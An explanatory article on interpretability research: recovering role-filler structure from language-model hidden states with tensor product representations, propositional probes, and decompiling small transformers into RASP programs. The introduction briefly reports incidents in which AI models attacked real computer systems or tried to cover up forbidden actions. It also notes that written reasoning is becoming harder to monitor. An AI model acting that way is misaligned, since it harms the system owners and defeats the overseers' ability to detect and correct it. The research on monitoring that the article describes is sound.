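Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse engineer networks completely. In March 2025, the team reported that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, particularly on kinds of text not in the training data, and it cut back its research on the autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that the team had moved to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and would measure its progress by experiments. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests as an influence on this change. That work addressed a practical question about a current model without first explaining the whole network.

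Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating hidden states into text was working. The need for such translations had also grown, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. After several incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators also wanted to know what the models had been representing when they acted. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translations in production, though Lindsey doesn't consider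 them reliable enough to be the main defence.

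## Can the way concepts are combined be recovered?

The methods that name the concepts in a hidden state mostly produce an unordered list, which doesn't show how the concepts are combined. This is called the binding problem. A translator that has found "cats", "dogs" and "chase" can't tell whether they combine as chase(cats, dogs) or chase(dogs, cats). The same problem arises in arithmetic and logic. As McCoy and colleagues point out, 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". Language models handle such differences well, so their hidden states must contain the arrangement in some form.

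An embedding space could represent "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated concepts, each with its own vector, so that two sentences with the same words in different roles would have different sums. But 50,000 words in 100 positions would need five million vectors, and a translator that had learned to recognize cats as a subject would have to learn separately to recognize them as an object. A code that builds the vector for "cats as subject" from a vector for cats and a vector for subject needs only 50,100 vectors, plus a rule for combining them.

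### Tensor product representations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a rule of this kind in the late 1980s. The rule treats a structure as a set of elements, called fillers, each paired with its position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role. A filler is combined with a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and writing the results in a table, or matrix. This operation is the tensor product, written ⊗. The sum of the matrices for all the pairs is a tensor product representation of the structure.

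Two dimensions are enough for a small example that leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences:

- cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1)
- subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1)

```
"cats chase dogs"

cats ⊗ subject  +  dogs ⊗ object
    1  0               0  0          1  0
    0  0        +      0  1     =    0  1

"dogs chase cats"

dogs ⊗ subject  +  cats ⊗ object
    0  0               0  1          0  1
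    1  0        +      0  0     =    1  0
```

The same words now give different matrices. Multiplying the matrix by the subject vector, (1, 0), recovers who does the chasing, a step called unbinding. It multiplies each number in a row by the matching number in the vector and adds the products. For "cats chase dogs", the rows give 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for cats. For "dogs chase cats", the result is (0, 1), the vector for dogs.

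Unbinding also works with less tidy role vectors. If object were (1, 1), the matrix for "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying it by (1, −1) instead gives (1, 0), the vector for cats, because (1, −1) yields 1 when combined with subject and 0 when combined with object. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) notes that every role has such an unbinding vector as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, that is, none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Role vectors with two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a role for the verb would require a third number. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, unbinding is no longer exact, though it can still be accurate.

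A hidden state is a vector and not a matrix, so the general formula has a further step:

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors of the i-th filler and its role, W is a table of fixed numbers that turns the summed matrix into a vector the length of the hidden state, and b is a constant vector. Because W can rotate and stretch the space, a hidden state may follow the formula exactly even if none of its individual numbers corresponds to a word or a position.

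According to the formula, each pair makes the same contribution to the hidden state regardless of what else the sentence contains, so contributions can be cancelled by subtraction. Subtracting the vector for the list 3, 1, 0 from the vector for 3, 5, 0 should cancel the 3 and the 0, leaving the difference between having 5 and having 1 in second place. Adding this difference to the vector for 2, 1, 7 should give the vector for 2, 5, 7. Zhang and McCoy tested such sums on small networks trained to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. In 99.2 per cent of cases, the result was closer to the vector of the right list than to that of any other list in the comparison.

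### Fitting the formula to small networks

Ordinary networks have no part that computes tensor products. McCoy and colleagues asked whether training nevertheless leads them to vectors of this form. Their method, called DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Record the vectors that a network produces for many inputs.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every element of an input.
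3. Give each filler and each role a vector, and adjust these vectors, W and b until the formula's results are as close as possible to the network's vectors.
4. For new inputs, calculate the vector from the formula, put it into the network in place of the network's own, and count how often the output is still correct.

The last step is a replacement test, and its score is the approximation accuracy. The researchers give the formula the letters or words of the input and it produces vectors, whereas a translator would turn vectors into symbols.

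Their first example is a recurrent network, which reads a list of up to six letters one at a time, stores it in a single vector of 64 numbers, and then writes the list backwards. They compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
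| Both directions | first and fourth from last | second and third from last | third and second from last | fourth and last | 21 |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

When positions were counted from both ends, the formula could replace the network's own vector with almost no loss of accuracy. The lowest accuracy across ten trained copies of the network was 99.98 per cent. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense because the network has to start with the last letter. The bag of words, which ignores order, also failed.

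McCoy and colleagues extended the test to four kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind language models, and to three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. Counting in both directions gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other. The neighbour scheme did worse in every combination, although it has far more roles and therefore more numbers to adjust. So the flexibility of the formula alone doesn't explain the good fits.

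By contrast, the bag of words worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. The structure that DISCOVER finds therefore depends on the network's task, and a translator that assumed every network stores the order of its input would sometimes be wrong.

### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has no single vector meant to represent a whole sentence, so the researchers used the hidden state at the full stop, where the whole sentence is available to the model. They studied five layers in each of seven open models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. To check first that this hidden state contains the sentence, they trained a separate decoder, a small transformer, to write out the preceding text from it. The decoder always reproduced sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." correctly. It usually reproduced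 exactly more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of longer sentences with varied grammar.

They then fed the decoder vectors built from the formula instead. With subject, verb and object as roles, the decoder reproduced every simple sentence. For lists, vectors that used each word's position from both ends as its role worked about as well as the real hidden states, and much better than vectors that used the previous word as the role. The position scheme had 12 roles and the previous-word scheme had 301.

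For the longer sentences, McCoy and colleagues found that word positions fitted clearly better than grammatical roles. Even when they trained new decoders to write the sentence's grammatical structure, vectors based on word positions gave the best results. The full stop thus seems to store mainly the position of each word. "Cats chased dogs" and "Dogs were chased by cats" describe the same event, but their words are in different positions. A translator that read only the full stop would have to parse each sentence before it could write the logical expression chase(cats, dogs) for both.

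The decoder reproduced more of these sentences from the formula's vectors than from the real hidden states it was trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 96 and 71 per cent respectively. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a noisy version of the role-filler structure and that the formula gives a clean one. They argue that the structure must be in the hidden states because the decoder learned to rely on it without being trained on the formula's vectors. They take this as evidence that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them.

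The formula also has an advantage because the researchers give it the right words in the right places. If the model's hidden state has nearly lost the seventh word, the formula restores it. This helps someone who wants to recover the sentence, but a faithful translation of the state would have to show that the word is weakly represented or missing.

Zhang and McCoy measured how much of the hidden state the formula reproduces, which is a separate question from whether a decoder can read it. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", in which only the subject, verb and object vary. The formula accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in embedding models, which are trained to summarize a text in one vector, and more than 60 per cent in the hidden states of three language models at the full stop. They suggest that the figure is lower for language models because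 these aren't specifically trained to summarize a sentence at its full stop.

Since only three words vary, the formula amounts to adding one contribution for each of them. Apart from imperfections in the fit, the remaining variance must depend on the particular combination of words. For instance, a model might represent how likely an actor is to see a chef, or what usually happens next when one does. Subject and object roles don't capture this. The unexplained variance may be unimportant for reproducing the sentence and still affect what the model writes afterwards.

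### Six tasks in one model

The decoder for full stops was a new network, so its success doesn't show that a language model uses the same structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS, in which the model itself had to work with the formula's vectors. It covered six tasks:

| Task | Simplified example | Answer | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 | 185 |
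| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. | 1,772 |
| Running code | Put "Q" in front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | 3,771 |
| Passive voice | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 1,130 |
| Present tense | The dancer recognized the tutor. | The dancer recognizes the tutor. | 1,130 |
| Questions | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? | 1,283 |

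For each task, the researchers fitted one formula per layer. They then replaced the hidden states of every token in the varying part of the prompt, in all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS write its answer. The experiment took just over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

The roles were more complicated than subject and object. In the scheme that worked best, each token's hidden state contains that token and all the tokens before it, and a token's role combines its own position with the position of the token whose state contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at "poet" holds five fillers, and the role of "spy" there is "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". Using both positions lets the formula express that "tall" should affect the noun it describes differently from other nouns. On every task, this scheme did better than four simpler ones, including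 a scheme in which each token represents only itself. GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate with the formula's hidden states as with its own, and the largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

These figures show how many answers are correct, but not whether the model gives the same answers as before. This matters for syllogisms because GPT-OSS solves only 76 per cent of them by itself. A formula that made it fail on a different 24 per cent would get the same score, even though the formula wouldn't faithfully describe how the model represents the syllogisms it gets wrong.

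### Changing one part of a structure

Because a tensor product representation is a sum, one can edit it by subtracting one role-filler pair and adding another. To turn the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U, one calculates:

new state = old state − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

The old state comes from the network, and the other two terms come from the fitted formula. The constant b does not affect the change. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting dogs ⊗ object from the matrix for "cats chase dogs" and adding cats ⊗ object gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Unbinding the object then gives (1, 0), so the matrix represents cats chasing cats.

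This kind of edit tests the individual symbols, which replacing the whole hidden state doesn't do. It also tests the proposed step in which a program turns a symbolic result back into a vector. The edit can be calculated from the symbols alone, whereas an interchange intervention needs a second input to copy a value from.

In GPT-OSS, one edit changes many hidden states. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", the researchers subtracted the old pair and added the new one at "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop, in each layer. They tried 31 types of edit on the six tasks, and on average the model's answer changed as intended 90.3 per cent of the time. For example, they gave the model −2 + 3 * −4, which is −14, and changed the 3 to an 8 in the hidden states, so the model should answer −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. In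 the programming task, edits to which function the code called succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and edits to which list it used succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

Other edits kept the words but changed their roles in the sentence. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98 per cent of cases, moving a prepositional phrase in 89 per cent, and moving a relative clause in 96 per cent, even though a verb in the clause sometimes had to change from singular to plural.

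When the researchers edited only a word's own hidden states, and not those of later tokens, they could still swap it for another word almost as reliably, but they could change its role much less reliably. So in GPT-OSS, a word's identity is fairly concentrated at its own token, while information about its place in the structure is spread over the tokens that follow. A translator would have to read several hidden states to recover who did what to whom.

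Since the full stops stored mainly word order, edits to a word's role might in fact change only its position in the line. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth. But in one sentence the adjective moves from the subject to the object, while in the other it moves from the object to a phrase that describes the object. If only word order mattered, the edit calculated for one sentence would also work on the other. For pairs like this one, edits worked at least 94 per cent of the time on the sentence they were made for and at most 7 per cent on the other. With relative clauses, edits applied to the other sentence worked up to 61 per cent of the time.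 So GPT-OSS represents grammatical structure when given a grammatical task, but in some constructions this is partly mixed up with word order.

### Combinations the formula has not met

A good fit and successful edits still don't prove that the network builds "cats as subject" out of cats and subject. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can store a separate, unrelated code for every pair it has been fitted to. That would be equivalent to storing the five million vectors that the tensor product was supposed to avoid.

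McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula again without certain pairs of item and position. For lists of letters, they left out every list with an A in first place or a C in third place, but kept lists with those letters in other places. They then tested the formula on lists with the missing pairs. It can calculate the right vector for a C in third place only if the network's code for that pair follows from its codes for C and for third place.

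Guessing can do fairly well on such a test, so they calculated how often it would succeed. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and A, C and D are in places where they never appeared in the examples used to derive the formula. The formula can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three places. These can be filled in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, one of which is correct. With n unfamiliar pairs of letter and place, the chance of guessing right is 1/n!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. With one unfamiliar pair, a guess is always right, so success in those cases is not evidence that the formula works. With five, the chance is 1 in 120.

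Most networks were far above this baseline, including all seven language models at full stops, although their earliest layer was sometimes at or below it. One of the small networks, a transformer trained to take letters from alternate ends of a list, was not clearly above it. Five of the six GPT-OSS tasks passed. In preliminary tests with two unfamiliar pairs, where guessing gives 50 per cent, these five scored 94 to 100 per cent, and the sixth, arithmetic, scored 43 per cent. For example, the formula apparently can't derive the model's code for 3 in first place from its codes for 3 and for first place. The accurate fit and the successful edits for arithmetic may therefore rest on a separate code for each number in each position.

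The result also depends on whether the researchers add a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions for its filler and role vectors. For the full stops in Llama 3.1, accuracy with five unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and 90 per cent with it. The improvement makes sense because a formula with fewer dimensions has less room for unrelated codes. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty on one group of withheld pairs and ran the final tests on another.

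To check the reasoning behind the test, they built two artificial encoders from random numbers. One used a tensor product, and the other assigned each pair an unrelated random vector. DISCOVER fitted both well when all the pairs were familiar, but with unfamiliar pairs it succeeded on the tensor product and failed completely on the other encoder.

They withheld the pairs only from the formula, though, and the language models had almost certainly been trained on the words in all these positions. Other studies have found that networks often handle new combinations poorly. McCoy and colleagues mention networks that had encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject and often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop a systematic code for the combinations in its training data but not extend that code to other combinations. If so, the formula could be wrong for the same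 unusual sentences that the model handles unreliably.

### How much the experimenter supplies

A person has to choose the roles before DISCOVER can start. For the programming task, one role was "third token inside the definition of *alter*, which appears as the second function". The researchers assigned it using a parser they wrote to work out the structure of the code. They chose the roles by hand because they wanted to know how networks represent structure, not which structures they represent. They note that a 2020 version learned its own roles for a small recurrent network. For text in general, nobody has a list of roles that covers everything a model may represent, such as irony, a speaker's doubts, or how one paragraph bears on the next.

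All six tasks also have exact solutions a programmer could write down. A symbolic description is most likely to work on such tasks, but people also need it least there. In ordinary prose, the boundaries between roles are less clear. The subject of "The key opened the door" is a tool, while the subject of "Maria opened the door" is a person who acts. A translator could label both the key and Maria as subjects, as a grammarian would, or give them different roles, which a program would need to reason about responsibility.

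The best-fitting scheme may not be the simplest one either. If a network stores only positions from the left, a scheme that counts in both directions will still fit perfectly, because the fitting procedure can give "first of four" and "first of six" the same vector. A program using the resulting symbols would then treat the two as different, even though the network doesn't. Ruling this out would require removing roles until the fit gets worse, which McCoy and colleagues leave to future work. Other known ways of binding vectors by multiplication are special cases of the same formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses. A fit also describes only the finished vectors, not how a transformer produces them.

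When researchers specify a structure in advance and train a map to find it, they may find it whether or not the network uses it. Sufficiently flexible maps have matched algorithms even to untrained models. McCoy and colleagues have several answers to this objection. Once the roles are chosen, the formula can produce only a narrow range of functions, and some plausible schemes did fail, such as positions from the left for the reversing network. DISCOVER is also trained only to reproduce vectors, so the prediction that its edits would work could have turned out wrong. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, is trained directly to find interventions that have the desired effect, so it can find directions that create a signal the model doesn't normally use. The strongest answer is the test on unfamiliar pairs, because a memorized alignment would fail it.

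These answers make it hard to explain the results as an artefact of training, except in arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that the model itself uses the chosen roles. "Subject noun" may only approximate what GPT-OSS represents, but closely enough for nine edits in ten to work. Several descriptions may fit the same evidence, as with other translations of networks.

### From hidden states to propositions

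To translate a new hidden state, one has to run the formula backwards by approximately undoing W and b, multiplying by the unbinding vector for a role, and finding the filler vector closest to the result. Zhang and McCoy show that an ordinary linear probe for "which word is the subject?" does the same thing as unbinding. Probes they constructed from the fitted formula performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. The role still has to be known, but one fitted formula can replace a separate probe for each question.

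Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe of this form directly. They studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello. Nobody told it about the board, yet its hidden states encode which of the 64 squares are empty, which hold a piece of the player whose turn it is, and which hold an opponent's piece. Standard probes need 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions to read this. Lee and colleagues instead gave every square a role vector r and each of the three conditions a filler vector f. A learned map turns the hidden state into a matrix B, and the score for a square being in a certain condition is:

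score = rᵀBf

The probe multiplies B by the filler vector and then by the role vector to get a single number. It was 99 per cent accurate, like the standard probes, with 58 per cent as many learned numbers. A general method for compressing the standard probes to the same size reached only 85 per cent, so the smaller size comes from the structure and not just from redundancy. About 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar role vectors were also neighbours on the board, many more than in two control experiments. When the researchers replaced one or more square-condition pairs in the hidden state, the model predicted the legal moves for the changed board almost without error.

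Lee and colleagues claim only that OthelloGPT's directions can be factored into squares and conditions, not that the model itself stores the two separately. With a role vector of 64 numbers per square, the probe has enough room to reproduce the 192 standard directions one by one. If it did so, its accuracy would not be evidence of shared structure. Lee and colleagues also note that one has to know what structure to look for, which is easy for a board game with 64 squares.

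Unlike these experiments, the propositional probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* produce logical statements, which they assemble from smaller parts. Given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", they first identify the names and occupations from the hidden states of the individual tokens. They must then determine which occupation belongs to whom.

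For this they use a binding subspace, a small part of the embedding space in which tokens that belong together have similar vectors. Suppose it has two dimensions and the tokens have these positions (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Position |
|---|---|
| Greg | (1.0, 0.1) |
| nurse | (0.9, 0.2) |
| Laura | (0.1, 1.0) |
| physicist | (0.2, 0.9) |

One can measure similarity by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Greg and nurse score 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, while Greg and physicist score 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.29. The translator therefore writes WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The same method gives WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

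This division of labour suits a translator because a probe that recognizes "nurse" doesn't have to be retrained for each person who might be one. The method can therefore produce statements about combinations that were not in its training data. It also reads the relevant tokens wherever they are, which fits the finding that a word's identity is concentrated at its own token. Unlike DISCOVER, it doesn't need anyone to supply the correct analysis of each new sentence.

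The predicates, however, come from a short list that its designers drew up, so a name that belongs with an occupation can only mean WorksAs. A relation between two things of the same kind is harder to recover, because cats are exactly as similar to dogs as dogs are to cats. A high similarity score would show that cats and dogs belong to the same event, but the translator would still need something like a subject role to choose between chase(cats, dogs) and chase(dogs, cats).

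## Can a model's computation be turned into a program?

Translating a model's computation means recovering a program whose steps correspond to the network's own, which is called decompilation. A formula for a finished hidden state isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the layers computed that state. Researchers have decompiled small networks that perform a single exact task, such as sorting a list. For full language models, they have so far traced only how the model arrives at particular answers.

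### A programming language shaped like a transformer

RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced the first one in 2021. Bau Lab's *Thinking Like Transformers*, a guide to their paper, describes it as a simple language designed to be compiled into transformer weights. According to Bau Lab's *RASP*, one aim was to find an upper limit on how many layers and heads a task requires. The attention part of a layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each copying information from its own selection of tokens.

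Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a version called D-RASP, which has four main operations:

- *select* compares tokens in pairs and gives each pair a score.
- *aggregate* turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted average over the tokens.
- *element_wise_op* applies the same function to each token's vector separately.
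- *project* turns a vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

The first two operations together correspond to an attention head, the third to an MLP, and the fourth to the unembedding. Every program starts with two variables, *token* and *pos*. For each place in the text, *token* holds a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token is there, and *pos* marks the position in the same way.

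In a *select*, the vector q(i) of the token that receives information meets the vector k(s) of a token that might supply it. A table of numbers A determines which combinations score highly:

score(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s)

*Aggregate* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for the current and earlier tokens.

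A program for finding the most frequent letter in a string needs just three lines (with the variables renamed here):

```
shares = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores = project(inp=shares, op=(inp == out))
answer = softmax(scores)
```

The empty brackets mean that no *select* affects the weights, so every token gets the same weight. Suppose the input is "a b a" with a marker before and after it. At the second marker, the average over the five tokens is 0.4 for "a", 0.2 for "b" and 0.2 for each marker. The second line turns the letters' shares into scores and ignores the markers. The third turns the scores into probabilities, which give "a" as the answer.

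### Compiling programs and training readable networks

Compiling a program into a transformer is easier than recovering a program from one. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Researchers can test methods for explaining networks on such a transformer because they already know the correct explanation. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes an attempt to reverse the process. The attempt starts by generating random RASP programs and compiling them to get matching pairs of programs and networks. But Tracr builds these networks to mirror RASP, and a network trained on examples may have a quite different internal structure.

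To make their Transformer Programs, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) changed the transformer so that its internal values and attention weights are discrete, trained it on a task, and automatically converted the result into readable code. This method suits someone who can choose how to build a network, but it doesn't translate an existing model.

Theorists had meanwhile conjectured that if a task has a short RASP program, an ordinary transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. According to Bakalova's (2026) summary of the decompilation paper, nobody knew whether such transformers actually carry out those programs, because there was no way to extract the programs.

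### Rewriting a trained transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole transformer in D-RASP without simplifying anything. The hidden state that enters the first layer is the sum of two parts, one for the token and one for its position. An attention score multiplies two such sums, one for each token in the pair, and the product expands into four terms, as in (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. One head in the first layer therefore becomes four *select* lines: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Two *aggregate* lines then carry the token and position information separately. A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines.

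This works only if the parts of the sum remain separate, but layer normalization normally mixes them. Before a layer uses a vector, it subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread. For (2, −2) the standard deviation is 2, and for (4, −4) it is 4, so both vectors become (1, −1). The effect of one part therefore depends on all the others. The researchers avoid this by dividing by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation. They prove that if this change leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, a D-RASP program with exactly the same inputs and outputs exists and can be calculated from the transformer's weights.

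An exact program can still be impossible to read. An *element_wise_op* may contain any function, so the rewriting puts each MLP into the program as a black box. The tables inside the *select* and *project* lines come straight from the weights and may have no obvious pattern.

The program also grows exponentially with the number of layers, because every path that information can take through the heads needs its own variable. In a model with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies their number by five. The researchers also try to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number. Starting from two variables, there are 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four. Each of the four heads in the fourth layer compares every pair of the 2,000 variables that exist by then, which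 takes 2,000² × 4 = 16 million *select* lines in total.

Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer model of this kind to find the most frequent letter, and its full translation has 16,201,616 lines. The translation of a one-layer model for the same task has 56 lines. After simplification, both translations became the three-line program above.

### Shortening the program

The simplification starts by removing connections. For each one, a training procedure learns whether to keep it or replace what it carries with a constant. The procedure minimizes the difference between the original model's output probabilities and those of the reduced model, plus a penalty for each connection that remains. It first considers connections between whole heads and MLPs, then individual paths through the ones that are left, and finally the separate *select* lines, so the researchers never have to write out all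 16 million lines. The training also finds the fixed numbers that replace the standard deviations.

Next, the pipeline tries to replace the learned tables and functions with simple ones from a library. One library table gives a high score when two tokens are the same, and another does so when one position comes directly before the other. A library function called "harden" replaces the largest number in a vector with 1 and all the others with 0. The pipeline accepts a replacement if the model behaves nearly as it did before.

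These replacements covered 34 per cent of the *select* operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the *project* operations and 19 per cent of the MLP functions. Although the extraction is automatic, a person has to interpret the rest by studying a picture of the table or a sample of the function's inputs and outputs.

Huang and colleagues measure success by match accuracy, the percentage of inputs for which the program makes the same prediction as the model at every token where the model has to give an answer. They call a decompilation successful if match accuracy is at least 90 per cent, and they choose the shortest program that meets this standard. Match accuracy averaged 95 per cent after all the steps, but a few programs became less accurate as they were simplified. For one model, the library replacements lowered match accuracy from 92 to 80 per cent on a task that requires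 finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved sequences.

Match accuracy is a replacement test of whether the translation is faithful. It shows that the remaining parts of the network are enough to produce the behaviour. Each line of the program comes from a known part of the network, so experimenters could also test the program by intervention, as causal abstraction requires.

### How a transformer copies a list

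One of the clearest programs comes from a two-layer model trained to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. The input is a start marker, the string and a "copy" marker, after which the model writes the string again and adds an end marker. With clearer names, and without the special rules for markers, the program is:

```
before   = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
previous = aggregate(s=before, v=token)
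match    = select(q=token, k=previous, op=(k == q))
next     = aggregate(s=match, v=token)
output   = softmax(project(next) + bias)
```

Suppose the string is 1 3 4 2 and the model has already written 1 and 3:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *token* | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | copy | 1 | 3 |
| *previous* | – | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | copy | 1 |

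The first two lines run in the first layer and store at each position the token before it, shown in the bottom row. The third line runs in the second layer. At position 7 the current token is 3, so the line gives a high score to any position where *previous* is 3, which here is only position 3. The fourth line fetches that position's token, 4, and the last line makes 4 the most likely output.

At the copy marker, the program selects the position after the start marker, which holds the first token of the string. After the model writes the final 2, *previous* is 2 only at the copy marker. The program produces no score for that marker, so a fixed bias toward the end marker determines the output, and the model stops.

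The program matches a single token, so the string must not contain repeats. In 1 3 1 2, the program would give 3 and 2 equal weight because each follows 1 once. Huang and colleagues also trained a model on strings in which single tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens can't. After 3,300 training steps, its program matched the last two tokens with two separate *select* lines. By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one symbol, and the program matched those symbols instead. The model was about equally accurate at both stages. Anyone who trains a model further would have to decompile it again, even if its answers stay the same.

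Researchers had already found the two-step copying mechanism in real language models and named it the induction head. They worked it out by hand, whereas here the pipeline produced it as code.

### Which models could be decompiled?

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as correctly nested brackets, and the model has to predict which symbols may come next. The researchers trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they tried many sizes and settings and kept the model that performed best on longer inputs.

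| | Models that generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Models that did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised were copying strings with repeats, adding binary numbers, and checking whether a string has an even number of 1s.

The programs were also fairly stable across training runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of the model that finds the most frequent letter, each with different random starting values. Pruning left seven different networks, but all ten copies decompiled to the same program, because D-RASP doesn't record which head or layer carries out a step. The programs for copying a string backwards varied more, with four different programs among nine decompiled copies.

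A short program isn't always simple. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program first calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is only one start marker, so dividing by its share turns the other shares back into counts. An MLP then allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. No library function matched this MLP, and the researchers inferred its rule from examples. The model for brackets up to twelve deep has a 14-line program with two MLPs, one of which corrects the other's errors. After a single opening bracket, for example, the first MLP lowers the score for another opening bracket and the second raises it again.

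### Why did the others fail?

Huang and colleagues argue that models which don't generalise rely on a messy mix of rules of thumb, so there is no short program to find. In their view, the failures to decompile these models reveal something about transformers rather than a flaw in the method. The results for the algorithmic tasks fit this explanation well, since in the main experiments the method decompiled every model that generalised and no others.

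The same results could also mean that the method works mainly on easy cases. It requires a model that still works when fixed numbers replace layer normalization and most of its connections are removed. A model could fail either condition even if its computation is orderly. Researchers also already expected short programs for many of the tasks.

One experiment helps to distinguish between these explanations. Six models were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones, so the pipeline may have failed only because it had to reproduce their erratic behaviour on long inputs. When the researchers restricted it to short inputs, the first stage of decompilation worked for three of the six. For the other three, fixing the normalization still brought the match close to zero, even though the models gave the right answers. Those three may well be as tangled as Huang and colleagues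 suggest, or they may depend on normalization in an orderly way that D-RASP can't express.

The authors' explanation accounts less easily for the five formal languages where a model generalised but couldn't be decompiled. The method succeeded for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but failed for three. A short program for depth three certainly exists, because changing the limit in the depth-four program would produce one. Either this model used a different procedure, or it used a simple one that the pipeline missed. A failed decompilation is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no readable algorithm.

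The retrained copies also weaken the evidence that models that generalise are more likely to be decompiled. In the task with three interleaved sequences, the pipeline decompiled two of ten copies although none generalised. In the task of copying strings with unique pairs, all ten generalised but the pipeline decompiled only seven. Such a link is inconvenient for monitoring in any case, since unreliable models most need explaining.

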